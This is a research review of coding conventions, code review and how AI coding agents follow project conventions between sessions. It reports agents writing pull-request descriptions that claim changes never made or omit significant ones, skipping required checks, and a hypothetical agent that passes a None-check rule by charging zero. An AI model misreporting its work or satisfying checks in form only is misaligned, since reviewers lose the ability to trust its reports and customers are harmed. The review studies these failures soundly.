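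| Rule | What it asks for | Phone driver | Television component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | A function's declaration is visible wherever code calls it | 27% of 56* | 14% of 35* |
| 12.13 | `++` and `--` are not mixed with other operators | 28% of 36* | 27% of 15* |
| 14.2 | Every statement has an effect | 26% of 258* | 2% of 770 |
| 10.1 | No risky automatic conversions between integer types | 11% of 516 | 15% of about 1,000* |
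| 5.1 | Names differ within their first 31 characters | 0% of 2 | 38% of 65* |

Rule 14.2 had the strongest result in the first project but was useless in the second, although the same company wrote both projects. Boogerd and Moonen name 8.1 as the only rule that did well in both, but 12.13 also did, according to their tables. Rule 12.13 is more interesting for reviewers than 8.1 because it bans expressions such as `total = count++ + tax`, which are easy to misread. However, it had only 14 hits across both projects, so the result is promising but not established.

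Three of the ten successful rules in the television component concerned conversions between number types. One of the component's architects had independently suspected that these conversions caused faults, and the team was already correcting them. In the architect's experience, violations of the other seven rules were less harmful.

The most frequently broken rule in the television component was a style rule that bans comments starting with two slashes. The code broke it about 183,000 times, but only 755 of those violations were on lines that developers changed to fix a fault. A reviewer who checked every warning would have had to read thousands of harmless comments.

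Boogerd and Moonen also describe a study by Basalaj that ranked 18 projects by their warnings and by their known faults. It highlighted 12 types of warning for which the two rankings agreed, but it reportedly tested nearly 900 types, so chance alone could produce that many matches.

### When fixing a violation adds a fault

Boogerd and Moonen warn that making code comply with a standard can increase its faults, because any edit can introduce one. They cite research by Adams in which 15% of fault corrections introduced a new fault. In the phone driver, 61 of the 72 rules had hit rates too low to justify a risk that high.

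Under Rule 13.2, for example, programmers should write `if (count != 0)` instead of `if (count)`. The driver contained 772 violations of this rule, and 31 of them (about 4%) were on lines that developers later changed to fix a fault. Correcting all 772 would therefore remove at most about 31 faults. If 15% of the corrections introduced a fault, they would add about 116.

The 15% figure is surely too high for such a simple edit, but even a 4% error rate would cancel out the benefit. The true benefit is probably smaller, since adding `!= 0` rarely fixes what was wrong with the line. A formatter that changes only spacing carries much less risk. The warning applies most to rules that require people to rewrite working logic by hand.

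It also applies more to existing code than to new code. A programmer who writes `if (count != 0)` from the start makes no extra edit, so a team can adopt a rule for new work without editing old files. In *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2009) extended their approach to three industrial projects and proposed that teams use their own bug history to choose rules and rank violations.

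The reported hit rates may be somewhat too low, because developers sometimes fix a fault by adding a missing check, which changes none of the existing lines, and because some faults may have remained undiscovered. Neither problem is likely to explain why so many rules had a hit rate of zero.

### Careful teams and tidy code

Comparisons between projects are also hard to interpret because careful teams may both follow style rules and write fewer bugs. Suppose one team plans its work, tests thoroughly and keeps to its style guide. Its code has five style violations and two bugs per thousand lines. Another team is always rushed, and its code has 20 violations and eight bugs per thousand lines. The tidier code has fewer bugs, but running a formatter on the rushed team's code could remove most of its violations without fixing any bugs.

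This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the care each team takes, affects both things a study compares. Boogerd and Moonen reduced the problem by comparing lines within a single project that enforced no standard. That rules out differences between teams, but differences between parts of the project could still explain their results. For example, rule 5.1, which concerns long names, had one of the highest hit rates in the television component. Long names probably don't cause many faults by themselves, so they may have been in code that was difficult for other reasons.

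Confounding can also make a rule look harmful. Boogerd and Moonen imagine a developer who adds a comment after every bug fix to explain what was wrong, in a style that the standard forbids. Violations would rise as faults fell, even though the comments didn't remove the faults.

Comparisons over time can also mislead. In the second half of the driver project, violations of 40 rules rose and fell with the number of open faults, but only seven of those rules were better than chance at locating the faulty lines. Developers had moved from adding features to fixing bugs, and many violations disappeared in the same period. A team that adopts a linter while also hiring testers or slowing its releases could see violations and faults fall together and wrongly credit the linter.

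Boogerd and Moonen measured where programmers had made mistakes. They did not measure which mistakes reviewers overlooked, so even a rule that located faults perfectly would not show that conventions help reviewers.

If style violations and bugs occur together mainly because haste causes both, the link may not hold for AI-written code. A coding agent can run a formatter and a linter until no warnings remain, so its code can look tidy even when the logic is wrong.

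## Do AI agents keep to a project's conventions from one session to the next?

Recent coding agents almost always follow a convention when all the code closest to their change follows it, even in a new session. They are less consistent when only some of that code follows it, and they often break rules that appear only in a project's documentation. These experiments tested whether agents follow conventions, but none counted the defects that reviewers found, so they don't show whether conventions help people catch defects.

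### What an agent does in a fresh session

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a function to a small web service for managing tasks and projects. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex. Each agent had to choose between two options that would both pass the tests, such as sending a task's ID as a number or as text.

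```python
{"id": task.id}        # sends 1
{"id": str(task.id)}   # sends "1"
```

The experiment covered six such choices, about names, data formats and code structure. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent 15 times on each version of the code, always in a new session.

When the code had no existing functions to imitate, the four agents made the same choices as one another in 359 of 360 sessions. For example, they all sent IDs as numbers. When every existing function did the opposite, the agents followed the code instead, again in 359 of 360 sessions. The instructions told them to follow the existing code's conventions, so agents may do this less reliably when nobody asks.

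Sessions disagreed more when the existing code was mixed. The service already had three files of code for tasks. The next table shows how many of the 15 sessions used text IDs, depending on how many of those files already used them.

| Task files that use text IDs | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 10 | 2 (of 14) | 0 | 1 |
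| 2 of 3 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 of 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The agents had no memory of earlier sessions, so their consistency between sessions came from the code. When one of the three files used text, Sonnet 4.6 chose text in ten sessions and numbers in five, so two of its sessions picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. As agents add to a repository, uniform code will probably stay uniform and mixed code will probably stay mixed. This is an inference, because every session started from the same code instead of building on another session's work.

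Agents also respond differently to the same mixed code. With one text file out of three, Sonnet 4.6 chose text ten times and GPT-6 Sol once. But GPT-6 Sol followed a single example more often than Sonnet 4.6 when the choice was between a lookup table and a chain of `if` statements. A team whose members use different agents may therefore get more varied code than a team that uses one.

Agents also didn't simply follow the convention used in most of the files. In a follow-up test with text IDs in two of the three task files, GPT-6 Sol used text in none, eight or all of its 15 sessions, depending on which two files had them. The file that lists tasks seemed to have the most influence, but the reason is unclear from the experiment.

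### The nearest files count most

The web service also had three files for projects, which did much the same jobs as the task files. Agents adding a task function mostly didn't follow them. Across all six choices, agents adopted a pattern in 347 of 360 sessions when only the three task files used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three project files did. Sonnet 4.6 had seen the project files in all 45 sessions where some of them used text IDs. In 22 of those it discussed the conflict, and it followed the task files every time.

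Python's style guide and Google's also give priority to matching the surrounding code. This helps a reviewer who reads the new function alongside that code, but it helps less if the reviewer normally works on the project files and expects the same pattern everywhere. A mismatch between the two could even cause a functional defect. Python treats `1` and `"1"` as different values, so code that compares a task's ID with a project's record of it would find no match if one were a number and the other a string.

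Zhu and colleagues found a similar preference for nearby code in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents followed the local way of handling errors in all 945 of the working solutions that the researchers could classify. They matched the local code less often on whether to wrap a response in an outer field called `data`, doing so in 355 of 417 working solutions. In the Go project, all the local code had the wrapper, but Sonnet 4.6 didn't add it in any of 30 sessions.

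An agent that copies nearby code this closely may also copy its mistakes, such as a missing check on the result of `total_price`. These experiments didn't test that, because every option in them was correct.

### Rules that only the documentation contains

Many conventions are not visible in the neighbouring code. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects into 823 rules that software could check. It then tested four models, each in two agent frameworks, on 500 real issues from those projects. The agents' changes passed the tests for about 83% of the issues but broke 43% of the rules that applied.

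How often agents followed a rule depended heavily on the type of rule. The first column of percentages is for agents given links to the project's documentation and told to look there first, and the second is for agents given a file listing all the rules. Each figure is an average across the two frameworks.

| Type of rule | Example | Followed with links | Followed with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Don't raise Python's most general exception | 84% | 86% |
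| Tests | Give test files names of a set form | 69% | 73% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | Describe the change in the past tense | 62% | 89% |
| Code quality | Code passes the project's formatters and linters | 41% | 55% |

The first row is high because models learn a language's common style in training and need little help with it. Training helps less with the other rows because conventions differ between projects. Only 12 of the 823 rules had a close counterpart in another project, and some rules conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one.

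The last row is surprising because formatters and linters are the easiest conventions for an agent to satisfy: it only has to run the tools and fix what they report. Some of the failures may be skipped checks rather than untidy code, since about half of all violations in successful runs concerned how the agent worked, such as whether it ran the tests before committing. Even so, an agent that can run a linter until no warnings remain may not do it.

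Agents often broke the rules without having read them. They tried to open the documentation in 29% of runs and retrieved any rules in 13%. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 76% of its runs in one framework, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 4%. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger ones may try to open the documentation more often.

These percentages are rough. An AI model wrote the software checks, and 64% of them only approximate the rule they are meant to test. Two experienced engineers examined a sample of 150 checks and accepted 87%.

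Many violations would not matter to a reviewer looking for functional defects. Under Django's conventions, tests should confirm a true-or-false result with `assertIs(x, True)`, but one agent used `assertTrue`. The rule makes tests stricter, because `assertTrue` also accepts other values that Python treats as true, such as 1. The lapse was harmless here because the function being tested returns only `True` or `False`.

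### When breaking a convention is the bug

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that did matter. Tiktoken is a library that splits text into tokens, the units that language models read. Its main function allows for malformed characters in the text. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
try:
    return encoder.encode(text)
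except UnicodeEncodeError:
    return encoder.encode(repair(text))
```

The researchers asked an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash to add a way to process long text in chunks. The agent kept the repair step in the existing code but left it out of the new branch.

```python
return encoder.encode(chunk)
```

The new code passed all 18 tests for the task but would fail on text that the old code could handle. This is a real example of the kind of defect illustrated by the fortieth call to `total_price`, since a reviewer could spot the missing step by comparing the two branches.

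The agent did not copy the nearby pattern here, although agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment nearly always did. This may be because Zhu and colleagues asked for a function much like the ones beside it, whereas chunking was a new feature and the agent had to recognise that an old precaution still applied.

In a study by He and colleagues, three models attempted 121 tasks from six Python projects, and the researchers checked the results against 160 conventions. Without extra guidance, the models met an average of 88% to 96% of the conventions that affect how a program behaves or works with other code, but only 25% to 34% of those on matters such as writing tests, updating documentation and following the project's style. The second group combines style with other duties, so it doesn't show how often the models broke style rules alone.

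### How AI-written code compares with human code

Older comparisons of AI and human style are weak evidence about whether today's agents follow a project's conventions. In 2024, Wang and colleagues classified code that GPT-4 and four small coding models had written for projects with no particular style requirements. Of the 1,557 distinct samples that passed the tests, they set aside only 73 for matching the human style. Differences were most common in formatting and in the choice of expressions and statements. The models generally wrote in similar styles, much as Zhu and colleagues' agents made the same choices when they had no code to imitate.

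Code in a different style isn't necessarily harder to read. Wang and colleagues found the models' code comparable to human code in readability. Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models*. They compared human code with the output of a GPT-4-based agent on 144 of the software company Atlassian's own tasks, and found small or negligible differences in measures such as length, complexity and the share of comments. Such measures cannot detect inconsistent naming, such as using `cart` for what the rest of the project calls a `basket`.

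In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people could work with AI-assisted code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The two phases had 151 participants in total, nearly all of them professionals.

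The developers in the second phase took about the same time with either kind of code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than a readability score because people had to understand the code well enough to change it. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions while a developer stayed in charge. The developers in the first phase may have corrected names and patterns that an agent working alone would have left unchanged. The experiment also did not measure how many defects people noticed.

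### What maintainers reject

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

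The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others had poor code quality. The study shows that tests miss faults reviewers care about, but it can't show how many patches were rejected for breaking conventions, because the poor-quality group included code that was too wordy as well as code that broke the project's standards.

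METR's study probably overstates the problem for current agents. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which METR found had improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual linters, so they may have objected to things that a tool would normally have caught first.

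Maintainers found functional defects that the tests had missed. But METR didn't know how many defects the patches contained, so it could not calculate what share the maintainers caught. It also did not compare detection in tidy and untidy patches.

### Telling an agent the rules

An instruction file gives every new session the same conventions, and some tools also store an agent's own notes between sessions. Instruction files work very well for a single, specific rule. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, all the existing code did the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Agents did what the researchers wanted in none of the 60 sessions without a rule and in all 60 with one in the instruction file. In the four open-source projects, successes rose from 0 to 117 out of 120.

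Agents followed an explicit rule more reliably than an example. When the researchers stated the rule in the task description and said that it took priority over existing code, agents followed it and passed the tests in 59 of 60 sessions. When the researchers gave only a line of code showing the preferred form, agents did both in 38. Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example of a text ID in all 15 of its sessions. An agent may give one example no more weight than any other piece of code, so a project that wants to change a convention should state the new one and say that it overrides the old.

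Long lists work less well. Dang and colleagues gave agents a file of all the rules they had collected for a project, up to 167. On average, agents followed about 66% of the applicable rules, compared with 57% when they had only links. They opened the file in 92% of runs, so most of the remaining failures came from agents that had opened it. With a long list, an agent has to work out which rules apply to its change and remember them while it works. Dang and colleagues also used different models from Zhu and colleagues, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

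Someone also has to write the rules down. Software built by He and colleagues does this, and it can infer unwritten conventions by comparing similar pieces of code, much as Engler and colleagues' bug finder did. In Jinja, a library for generating web pages, it found that functions for picking one item from a list all return the same special value when the list is empty. It correctly excluded functions that add up or join the items from this rule. In a sample of the conventions it produced, 86% were correct. When agents were given the full set, the share of style, testing and documentation conventions they followed rose from 25–34% to 33–49%.

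### Do instruction files lead to better code?

Agents that follow more rules don't necessarily write fewer bugs. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known ones. Developers of the less well-known projects had already added instruction files, which averaged 641 words. The agents worked with no instruction file, an AI-generated one or, where it existed, the developers' own.

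| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 300 | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-generated | 138 | −2% | +23% |
| Developers' own | 138 | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, but that doesn't show they were better than having no file.

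The files did affect the agents' behaviour. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. Descriptions of how the repository was organised did not help them find the right files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using instruction files for requirements that an agent could not find in the project's general documentation, such as unusual conventions.

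*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness when it tested two agents on three Python projects whose context files contained style guides, design notes and error-handling rules. It could not rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points.

Both studies measured success with tests, so they don't show whether the files made code more consistent or easier to review. They suggest that a typical instruction file won't greatly reduce the number of bugs that reach a reviewer. If it improves review, it will do so mainly by making the code easier to check.

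The developers' file could still be worth the money. With it, the cost of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.15 to $1.30. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the file would have to save nine seconds of their time per task to cover the increase, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Checks that must pass

An agent can overlook an instruction, but it can't merge a change that fails the formatter or linter if the project's server requires both to pass. The check is the same in every session, regardless of which model wrote the code or what context it has from earlier sessions. Agents can also use these tools while they work. Atlassian's agent, for example, sends compiler and linter errors back to the model, which revises the code until it passes.

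The case for blocking changes that break conventions is strongest where agents could easily comply but often don't. Even with the full list of rules, the agents Dang and colleagues tested followed only 55% of those on code quality, which include passing the project's formatters and linters. An automatic check would make the instruction to pass these tools unnecessary and leave more room in the instruction file for conventions that ordinary tools can't judge.

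| Layer of convention | Instruction file | Check that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Can state the rules, but a formatter is more reliable | A formatter can enforce nearly all of them |
| Form of names | Can ask for `total_price` rather than `totalPrice` | A linter can enforce this |
| Meaning of names | Can list the project's word for each concept | A linter catches few poor choices |
| Idiom | Can state preferences and explain exceptions | A linter catches the constructs it has rules for |
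| Project-wide patterns | Can say how to handle errors, and where | Usually needs a check written for the project |

Projects may be able to write more of their own checks than they do now. An AI model wrote Dang and colleagues' checks from the projects' documentation. The checks averaged 43 lines of code each, and checking a finished run took about a fifth of a second at most. A project that used such checks to block changes would still need to review the checks carefully, because a faulty one could reject correct code every time.

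A check can also make an agent's code uniform without making it right. Suppose the shop adds a rule that a test for `None` must follow every call to `total_price`. An agent could satisfy the rule like this:

```python
total = total_price(prices, basket)
if total is None:
    total = 0
charge(customer, total)
```

All 40 calls would now pass the check, and a customer with one unpriced item in their basket would get the whole basket for free.

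## What does a reviewer lose when the author cannot remember writing the code?

Once an agent's session ends, a reviewer can no longer ask it about the intent behind the code, and the next session may repeat a mistake the reviewer has already corrected. Stored rules, session logs and tests can partly make up for this. Most of the evidence concerns what reviewers say they need and how agents behave, not how many defects reviewers find.

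Peer review developed around human authors and relies on four assumptions about them, some of which fit agents better than others. The first two are that the author knows why the code is the way it is and learns from the reviewer's comments. The third is that the author has stable habits, so a reviewer can look harder for missing checks in the work of a colleague who often forgets them. The fourth is that the author is responsible for the result, which includes fixing the code when it fails.

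### What the author knows

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that the code and documentation are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the code relates to the outside world, justify it, and see how best to change the program when needs change.

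One of his examples concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, written design discussions and group A's advice, but several of its major proposals made no use of facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

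Group A was reviewing group B's proposals, so the reviewers had the theory and the authors lacked it. A new agent session is in much the same position as group B. Even with good documentation, it may write working code that doesn't fit the design, and catching the problem then depends on whether the reviewer understands the program.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) explains that, on Naur's view, a programmer who uses a coding agent has to hold the whole theory in mind. The paper is more hopeful than this, arguing that well-written prose can convey a theory effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory must now be kept mainly in the code, because agents remember nothing between sessions and because people can inspect, run and verify code.

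Naur drew his examples from his own experience or from people directly involved, so they are illustrations of his view rather than measurements. In the compiler case, one set of documents failed to convey a design, which doesn't show that every set would. He called recovering a theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but the case better supports his milder warning that the attempt is costly and may produce a different theory.

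Reviewers seem to want what Naur described. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Interviewees said the main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Questions and answers about this were the second most common kind of comment, ahead of comments on defects (14%). Programmers also said that finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other aim of review.

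To get that understanding, reviewers read the description, ran the code and sent emails. They talked to the author in person between 20% and 40% of the time. Bacchelli and Bird did not measure whether reviewers who did this found more defects.

### Remembering a reason and working one out

An agent will usually give a reason when a reviewer asks for one, but it is hard to know where that reason came from. For example, a reviewer might ask why `total_price` skips every item whose name starts with `gift_`, a rule that also makes gift cards free.

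Someone who wrote the function last week might reply that the manager wanted free gifts left out, and add, "I didn't know the shop sold gift cards," which exposes the defect. A new agent session that has only the code might reply that the function skips gift items because they are free. This explanation is sensible and may match the original reason. But because the agent inferred it from the code, it can't reveal that the code does something its author never intended. It could even persuade the reviewer that someone decided to give gift cards away.

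People also invent plausible reasons for things they did, so a human author's answer isn't always a memory. An agent that is still in its original session can consult the instructions it received and the files it read. If the instructions were to "leave out free gifts", the agent can quote them, and the reviewer may notice that gift cards are not free gifts. A reviewer therefore learns more by also asking where a reason comes from.

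Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication differed, 38% described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. Respondents were also asked about a change that claimed to reorganise code without affecting its behaviour. If the tests passed, 52% were likely to accept the change without further explanation from a person, and 20% from an AI. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the AI question always came second and mentioned a human explanation.

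Having another AI review the code may not make up for this loss. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked about reasons and passed on knowledge.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A pull request's description is often the only account of the change a reviewer gets from an agent. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents matched the code.

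```text
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file part checks whether the change includes the kinds of file that the description mentions, so a description that mentions new tests loses points if the change has no test files. The task part checks whether the wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues classed a description as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61 out of 1.

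| | Highly inconsistent | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 406 (1.7%) | 22,841 |
| Accepted | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| Average time to merge, if merged | 55.8 hours | 16.0 hours |

The 1.7% is probably an underestimate. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not clear mismatches. Correcting for both errors gives about 2.4%, but this estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

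Inconsistent pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, but the extra 40 hours are elapsed time, and most of that may have been waiting. The difference therefore doesn't show that reviewers spent longer on them or missed more defects. The average also depends heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 77 of the 115 inconsistent pull requests that merged and was the only agent with a statistically significant difference. Inconsistent pull requests were still slower to merge after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

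Unfinished work may explain much of the difference in acceptance. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests contained little to review.

Gong and colleagues examined 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. 45% of the descriptions claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes. Omissions may be more dangerous for a reviewer looking for functional defects, because nothing in the description points to the undescribed code.

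An agent typically writes the description in the same session as the code, so forgetting probably isn't the main cause of these mismatches. An agent can give an unreliable account even with its context intact. The study had no human comparison group. A developer told Bacchelli and Bird that people can also say they are doing one thing "while they are doing many more of them".

### Habits and responsibility

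An agent's coding habits carry over between sessions better than its reasons do, because the habits come largely from the model and the software around it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, separate sessions nearly always made the same choice when the surrounding code was uniform. Agents may also have recognisable weak points. Gong and colleagues found that 74% of Copilot's mismatched descriptions claimed changes it hadn't made, while Cursor's most common fault, at 53%, was leaving out significant changes. A reviewer who knew this could check that the diff contains the changes Copilot describes, and look for changes that Cursor's descriptions omit.

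That knowledge can go out of date when an agent's developer releases a new model. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so a reviewer used to looking for the older model's untidy code would have had to adjust. Other updates change less. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol made almost identical choices when Zhu and colleagues gave them tasks with mixed code. A team could test a new version on a few old tasks to see whether it still makes the mistakes reviewers have learned to expect.

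An agent can't answer for its code as a colleague can, so reviewers look for a person who will. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 42% of respondents wanted evidence, before starting a detailed review, that a known person would maintain the AI-written code, and 32% checked for an explicit statement of ownership. One said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". These are reported preferences, but they suggest that responsibility is the easiest of the four assumptions to preserve, because a person can take it on whichever agent wrote the code. That responsibility is less useful to a reviewer if the person doesn't understand the code.

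| What takes over | Reasons for the code | Lessons from earlier reviews | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new session of the same agent | Only what is on record | Only what is on record | Mostly the same |
| A different agent | Only records it can access | Only records it can access | Often different |
| A new version of the model | Only what is on record | On record, though the model may follow them differently | May change |
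| A human colleague | The record, plus what the author can still explain | The record, plus what the author passes on | Different |

Naur thought a new programmer had to work closely with people who already had the theory, much as someone learns a musical instrument under guidance. A new agent session usually starts with files instead of that guidance.

Coding conventions can hide handovers between agent sessions. An agent can copy the style of nearby code without knowing the reasons behind it, so a file may look like one person's work when agents wrote it over a dozen sessions. A uniform style is at least weak evidence that someone understands the whole file when people wrote it, but weaker evidence when agents did.

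### People forget too

Human authors also forget their code, so the contrast with agents can seem exaggerated. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) asked 60 open-source developers to pick a file they had worked on and rate, without looking at it, how well they knew it. The researchers compared the ratings with the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve.

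```text
R = e^(−t/s)
```

Here *R* is the share of a file that a person remembers, *t* is the number of days since they last edited it, and *s* is the strength of their memory. For the 27 developers who had made only one edit, the median *s* was 65. On this curve, an author remembers 95% of a file after three days, half of it after about 45 days and 6% after six months.

Reviewers usually see a change soon after the author finishes it, when the author still remembers most of it, so forgetting affects them less than it affects someone who returns to old code. People also refresh their memory as they work. Developers who had edited a file on more days said they knew it better (rank correlation 0.67). An agent may have edited a file 50 times, but it starts its next session with no memory of that work unless something has stored it.

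The ratings are opinions, and a test of developers' memory gave different results. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig asked 17 experienced developers about their own systems, most of which were small, and checked the answers against the code. The developers got 80% right on average. They remembered a file's purpose better than details such as a function's parameters, and their accuracy about code was not significantly related to the time since their last edit.

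An agent has almost the opposite strengths. It can reread every parameter in seconds, but it can't recover a purpose that nobody wrote down. A human author who remembers what a file is for may still not remember why one line skips gift cards, and neither study tested whether authors could explain such details. If the human author left years ago, a reviewer may be no better off than with an agent.

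### A correction on Monday

Suppose an agent builds a page for repeat orders that calls `total_price` and sets `total = 0` if a price is missing, so the customer gets the whole basket free.

The reviewer explains that a missing price must stop the sale, and the agent replaces `total = 0` with `return show_error("Price missing")`. On Thursday, in a new session, the agent adds subscriptions in another file and needs to call `total_price` again. A human author would probably remember Monday's conversation, but the new session does not include it.

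Without a stored rule, what the agent writes depends largely on the code it reads. If the nearby calls all stop the sale, the agent will probably do the same. If there are no nearby calls, or if older ones charge zero, it may well write `total = 0` again. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes this problem, in which the agent repeats a mistake because it has no way to retain the correction.

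When the author cannot remember writing the code, the reviewer has to catch the same defect again. If ten later sessions each repeated the defect and reviewers caught half of such defects, close to the rate in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, five would reach customers.

Now suppose that on Monday the reviewer also adds a rule to the project's instruction file:

```text
If total_price returns None, stop the sale and show an error.
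Never charge zero: the customer would get the whole basket free.
```

If agents followed the rule every time, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did with a single rule, it would prevent all ten defects. If they followed it only 66% of the time, as Dang and colleagues' agents did with a long list of rules, 3.4 of the ten defects would still reach a reviewer and 1.7 would reach customers. In every case, reviewers catch 50% of the defects that reach them.

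*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* proposes turning every accepted review comment into a rule, so that an agent learns to avoid more and more mistakes. Its evidence comes from 11 recorded sessions, too few to show that the agent keeps improving as the list of rules gets longer. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that it might not. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that reminding a small agent, based on Google's Gemma 4 model, of its last finding made no measurable difference. Storing a lesson doesn't guarantee that an agent will apply it, though a stronger model might make better use of a reminder.

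A rule can also be too narrow. This one covers only `total_price`, but Thursday's code might call `shipping_cost`, which returns `None` for an unknown address, and charging zero there would be the same mistake. Naur argued that programmers recognise such similarities but can't reduce them to rules. A capable model may extend the rule to shipping, especially since the rule includes its reason, but a reviewer can't count on that.

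### What can stand in for memory?

| Substitute | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Lessons from earlier sessions | Reasons, unless someone stored them too |
| Session log | What the agent did and was asked to do | Lessons, unless someone turns them into rules |
| Decision record | Reasons for choices that people discussed | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Test | The intended result in a particular case | Why anyone wanted that result |

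None of these makes an agent answerable for its code, although a decision record can name the person who is. Session logs can also help reviewers learn an agent's habits.

GitHub (2026) has built a memory system for Copilot that stores short facts about a repository, each with references to the lines of code that support it. For example, a memory might record that a version number must match in three files. A new session receives the most recent memories, with an instruction to check a memory's references before using it. Copilot's coding and reviewing agents can use each other's memories.

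In a live comparison, developers merged 90% of Copilot's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on its review comments was 77% positive with memories and 75% without. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but neither measures defects. Developers might have merged more code because it was more correct or because it looked more familiar.

GitHub also tested the reviewing agent on a set of pull requests. Memories increased its precision, the share of its findings that were right, by 3%, and its recall, which corresponds to the detection rate, by 4%. This is closer to evidence about defects, but GitHub didn't publish the starting figures. Because the reviewer was an AI, the result also doesn't show that people find more defects in code written by an agent with a memory.

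Checking memories against the code protects agents from outdated facts. When GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code, agents consistently noticed and corrected them. The same check could mislead an agent when the memory is right and the code is wrong. Suppose the reviewer's correction on Monday fixed one call to `total_price`, while 39 older calls still charge zero. An agent that compared the new memory with those calls might conclude that the memory was wrong and replace it with a description of the defect. GitHub's published tests don't cover this case.

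Memories can also disappear too soon. According to GitHub's announcement of the feature (2026), they expire after 28 days, although agents can store a useful one again to keep it. A lesson about code that runs once a year could expire long before anyone needs it, whereas a rule in an instruction file stays until someone removes it. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) points out that a file helps only if the agent chooses to read it, and argues that the best time to bring up an earlier failure is just before the next attempt.

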